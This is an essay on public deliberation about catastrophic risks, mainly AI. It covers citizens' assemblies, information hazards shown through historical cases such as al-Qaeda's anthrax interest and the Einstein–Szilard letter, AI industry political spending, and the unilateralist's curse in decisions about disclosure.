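In late 2024, an Irish patients' organisation brought together a citizens' jury, a smaller version of an assembly, to discuss AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that its 24 members made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and wanted AI always to work alongside people. In Switzerland, a university research centre held an assembly for the French-speaking cantons in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center, the organisers chose 40 people from 7,000 random addresses. The center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* summarises the members' 20 proposals, which were mostly about privacy, transparency and human control.

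No government had to reply to either group, and neither group seems to have changed a law so far. They mostly discussed ordinary uses of AI. Human control matters for catastrophic risk too, but requiring a doctor to check a diagnosis would not help with a model that escapes from its developer.

The main political result has been requests for more assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee included one among the 85 recommendations in its first report on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the committee repeated the request in its second report. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar proposal for a permanent British assembly, which came from a meeting of invited stakeholders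 rather than randomly chosen members of the public.

Some plans for public deliberation are global. A coalition launched at the 2025 Paris AI summit wanted to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries, according to Democracy Without Borders. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a world assembly on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) explains that companies and governments might all prefer to slow down together, but each races because it doesn't trust the others. They need a way to verify restraint and a witness that every side believes.

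An assembly independent of the companies and governments might be more credible than evaluators whom the companies hire. But its members could not inspect a data centre, so they would still depend on other people's technical reports. The governments would also have to let their citizens take part freely, which seems unlikely in China. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a global assembly in principle but warns that there may not be a few years to spare for one. A forum post, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, suggests using assemblies before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do during one. Because assemblies are slow, this seems a better use of them than managing the emergency itself.

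### Judging rare and technical risks

Critics doubt that ordinary people can judge such subjects. Cowing asked why anyone needed NASA if "random folks off the street" could choose between a nuclear device and a spacecraft that rams an asteroid. Results from the forums partly address this doubt. When participants discussed who should be in charge, they raised twice as many plausible problems as the background material had mentioned. After the event, they were also less likely to feel that they needed more information before forming an opinion, though this confidence does not necessarily mean their opinions were sound.

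Larger studies show that people do reconsider their views. In 2021 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford had 962 Americans discuss climate and energy policy online in small groups. Their average views changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, mostly towards doing more about climate change. These changes do not prove that the new opinions were better, but they make it unlikely that participants only repeated what they already thought. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) summarises research finding that such groups deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by how elites present an issue.

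The objection holds for technical questions. A hundred citizens cannot estimate the probability that an AI system will escape human control, however long they deliberate. But they can judge what probability is acceptable, and scientists have no special authority on that question.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, gives an example from around 2000, when physicists considered whether a new particle collider in New York State might create a "killer strangelet", a particle that would set off a reaction consuming the Earth. They had good theoretical reasons to rule this out. One group also used the survival of the Moon to calculate upper limits on the risk, and its first draft described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group removed the remark after Kent criticised it. An ordinary citizen would probably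 have noticed that a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the world is too high to call comfortable. Kent wanted independent risk specialists involved as well, and objected to leaving the decision to the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory consulted.

The two questions are hard to separate when experts disagree about the probability, as they do about AI. The organisers' choice of witnesses could then decide the result. Holding two assemblies on the same question, with different organisers choosing the witnesses for each, could test for this. If both reached similar conclusions, a government would have much better reason to trust the conclusions.

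### Governments that choose the advice they like

The best evidence on what governments do with the public's proposals comes from a 2018 study by Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues, which followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish towns and cities. Councils were more likely to carry out a proposal if it was cheap, had support within the council and did not challenge existing policy. They were also more likely to carry out proposals from better-run processes, but the other three factors mattered more.

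Ireland's farm tax, France's weakened flight ban and NASA's choice of an option it already leaned towards all fit this pattern. The problem is worse for catastrophic risks than for a new park, because the measures that would reduce those risks most are often expensive and unwelcome to powerful people or organisations. A government could hold an assembly on AI, adopt its advice on labelling chatbots, ignore its advice on testing unreleased models, and still claim to have listened to the public.

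Elected politicians have a right to reject an assembly's proposals, because nobody voted for its members. The Belgian rule preserves that right but makes selective adoption harder to hide, since the parliament has to explain each refusal in public. Organisers could also ask officials to list, before the first meeting, the measures they already intend to adopt, so that anyone could later see which ones the assembly had added. A list like this from 2019 would have made the French dispute much easier to settle.

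## How engagement can increase a risk

Engagement can make a risk worse. A warning can draw attention to a dangerous capability, start or speed up a race to build it, or provoke organised opposition to the measures that would control it. By contrast, a government that ignores a citizens' assembly wastes the members' time but probably leaves the risk unchanged.

### Warnings that reach the wrong people

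*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Analysts who brief officials seldom have anything as obviously dangerous as a weapon's blueprint to leak, but they can create subtler hazards. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is enough to create a risk, because a capable reader can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a possibility that is already public. An attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm for the most effective one, and a good report on a country's worst vulnerabilities shortens that search.

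A message between two al-Qaeda leaders is the best evidence that public warnings about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, that they had learned of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make. The two men started a small weapons programme the following month.

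The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* traces the message to Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who bought two computers in Kabul after the American invasion. The claim that they came from Atif's office rests on the seller's word alone, but letters to al-Zawahiri found near Kandahar support the existence of the programme. The warning al-Zawahiri had in mind may have been a television appearance in November 1997, when the US defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington.

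George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both explanations could be true, if the Tokyo attack made al-Qaeda interested in unconventional weapons generally and American warnings directed it towards biological ones. Al-Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague in private, so his message is decent evidence that the warnings contributed. The programme's budget was a few thousand dollars, and there is no public evidence that it ever produced a weapon.

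According to the message, the claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Qaeda's attention. Cohen could have argued for better defences without making that claim. But saying nothing can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He and two fellow refugees, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. The letter, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, said that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certainly achievable, and that very powerful bombs were conceivable but much less certain. Einstein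 suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and help speed up the experiments.

The letter gave two reasons to worry about Germany: the country had reportedly stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating some of the American work. This was thin evidence of a weapons programme, but Germany did begin one that year. The physicists could not have known that it would get little government support and never come close to building a bomb.

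The physicists could perhaps have foreseen that an American programme might outlast its purpose. The letter did not discuss what should happen if Germany failed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who came to think he had overestimated the German threat, left the Manhattan Project, but the project carried on. In 1945 Szilard circulated a petition among its scientists because he now feared the use of an American bomb. Einstein later called the letter "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). He was judging with hindsight, and the warning was reasonable given what the physicists knew in 1939.

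It is also unclear how much the letter changed. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on 11 October (FDR Library, *Found in the Archives*, 2011), and Roosevelt replied eight days later that he had convened a board to investigate uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers the letter vital. The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), noting that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and that by early 1941 the committee he set up had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. A British committee then found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell them. The American work sped up only after that.

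MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It too casts doubt on the idea that Roosevelt's committee caused the later acceleration. Its account is more convincing because it explains why so little happened for two years. But even if Einstein's letter did not lead to the Manhattan Project, a similar warning to the British government probably did. The British effort owed a great deal to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who were also refugee physicists afraid of a German bomb.

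### Did warnings about AI create the AI companies?

Some critics accuse people who warned about AI of repeating this history. People who worried about AI did help start or fund the work at all three leading American developers.

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, began as an independent company in 2010. Its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Legg said in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century.

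OpenAI's origins are better documented because Elon Musk, one of its founders, later sued the company. In a May 2015 email disclosed in the lawsuit, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." Musk's 2024 complaint described OpenAI as a counterbalance to Google and DeepMind. Both men had publicly recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

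In 2023 Altman went further, saying that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was by then a fierce critic of OpenAI, so Altman may have been partly teasing. The 2015 email is better evidence because Altman wrote it privately, before the company existed.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who also funds existential risk research, led its first large investment round.

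The usual reply is that the field would have grown anyway. In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google and Facebook soon competed to hire people who could build such systems. In 2017 Google researchers outside DeepMind published the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. Neither advance depended on anyone's fear of superintelligence. Legg had also become interested in advanced AI through the futurist Ray Kurzweil's optimistic writing.

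This shows that powerful AI would probably have arrived without the warnings, but it might have arrived later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success led Google and others to rush out their own products. In Bostrom's terms, the release was an idea hazard because it showed every competitor what was possible. If OpenAI made this happen two years earlier, governments and safety researchers had two fewer years to prepare. However, companies founded by people worried about AI may take more precautions than the companies that would otherwise have led the field.

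The warnings probably did a lot to determine which companies lead and somewhat less to determine how fast AI advanced, though nobody can measure either effect. Some of the founders also heard the warnings in an unhelpful form. They heard that AI would be immensely powerful, that it was coming whatever anyone did, and that the wrong people might build it first, which together gave them a good reason to start a company.

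### Opposition from parties and companies

In 1997 about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans.

Companies had organised against climate policy well before this gap opened. Oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming was under way. They were responding to the prospect of regulation, which would have worried them whatever tone scientists had taken.

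The choice of messenger may explain more of the division among voters. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage with opinion polls and found that Republican scepticism about climate change tended to follow messages from Democratic politicians. Al Gore, the best-known climate campaigner, had been the Democratic candidate for president. But American parties were moving apart on many other issues over the same years, so climate advocacy doesn't explain all of the division.

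With AI, the opposition came sooner and with more money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on American elections), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network aims to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them.

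Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026. Public First, a rival network that has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

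Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign. Most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the super PAC networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge reported that critics attributed this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs.

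Public First, which spent part of the $79 million, was on the side of safety advocates, so not all of the money was a backlash against them. The attack on Bores was clearly a response to a safety law. But Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and a single national rulebook would also override state AI laws passed for other reasons. The industry would probably have spent heavily against any costly regulation.

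The results also suggest that such spending is less powerful than politicians fear. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of the crypto groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them, so a few expensive defeats may weaken that influence. However, what happened to Bores may still deter legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

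### When the most optimistic group decides

Even if every group means well, one of them can misjudge a harmful warning and release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take an action alone, the action happens too often. The person with the highest estimate of its value decides whether it happens, and that estimate is likely to be too high.

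If each of N groups has a probability p of mistaking a harmful disclosure for a useful one, the chance that at least one of them discloses is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose five groups know about a vulnerability. Each has a 20% chance of judging a harmful disclosure to be useful, and the same chance of judging a useful one to be harmful. The table compares three ways of deciding whether to disclose.

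| Who must favour disclosure | Chance of disclosure if it is harmful | Chance of disclosure if it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 67% | Almost 100% |
| At least three of the five | 6% | 94% |
| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

A majority vote prevents most of the harmful disclosures and loses few of the useful ones. If both kinds are equally common, letting each group decide alone is better than a vote only when the good from a useful disclosure is more than about ten times the damage from a harmful one. If every group has a veto, the most pessimistic group decides, and two-thirds of useful disclosures are never made. The example assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. A vote helps less if they read the same reports and share the same biases.

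A vote to withhold research only works if it includes everyone who could publish it. In 1939, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold results about nuclear chain reactions, while Enrico Fermi wanted to publish them but agreed to accept the majority's view. Their agreement hardly mattered, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined to hold back a similar paper. According to MIRI, the publication of Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

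The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of secret documents about the Vietnam War, a difficult case for their own argument. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg, and that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. The case for acting alone is strongest when everyone else who knows the secret has an interest in keeping it. That condition fits a company hiding a dangerous test result better than five research groups all trying to prevent a pandemic.

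### Precautions before a briefing

Analysts should therefore consult their peers, including the other groups that could publish the same thing and at least one person with no stake in publishing, before they disclose anything that might be hazardous. They can often describe the type of finding without sharing the details, which may be the hazard. Such restraint is possible even in a competitive field. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February.

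Briefing officials privately before going public is usually safer. Al-Zawahiri learned from public warnings, and a private briefing to a health ministry would have been much less likely to reach him. Private meetings also give analysts time to find supporters in more than one party before the issue becomes associated with one of them. Analysts cannot take back a television interview, but if officials do nothing after a private briefing, they can still publish a version without the hazardous details.

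Keeping a warning private does not prevent a race, though. Einstein's letter and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum were both private. Before briefing a government or company about a powerful technology, analysts should ask how the recipient could use the information other than to protect people. If the recipient could use it to build the technology first, analysts should spend less of the meeting on how powerful the technology will be and more on how rivals could verify each other's restraint.

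Analysts should also lead with countermeasures. An official deciding whether to require screening of DNA orders needs to know what screening costs and what it would stop, not how pathogens rank by danger. Measures that help against many threats, such as better ventilation or stockpiles of protective equipment, are especially good topics because discussing them reveals little about which threat worries the analysts most.

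Engaging policymakers without increasing the risk is hardest when no defence exists. The physicists who warned Roosevelt in 1939 about a German atomic bomb could offer little protection against it except the threat of an American one. Analysts in that position can at least propose, in the same letter as the warning, the conditions under which work on the weapon should stop.
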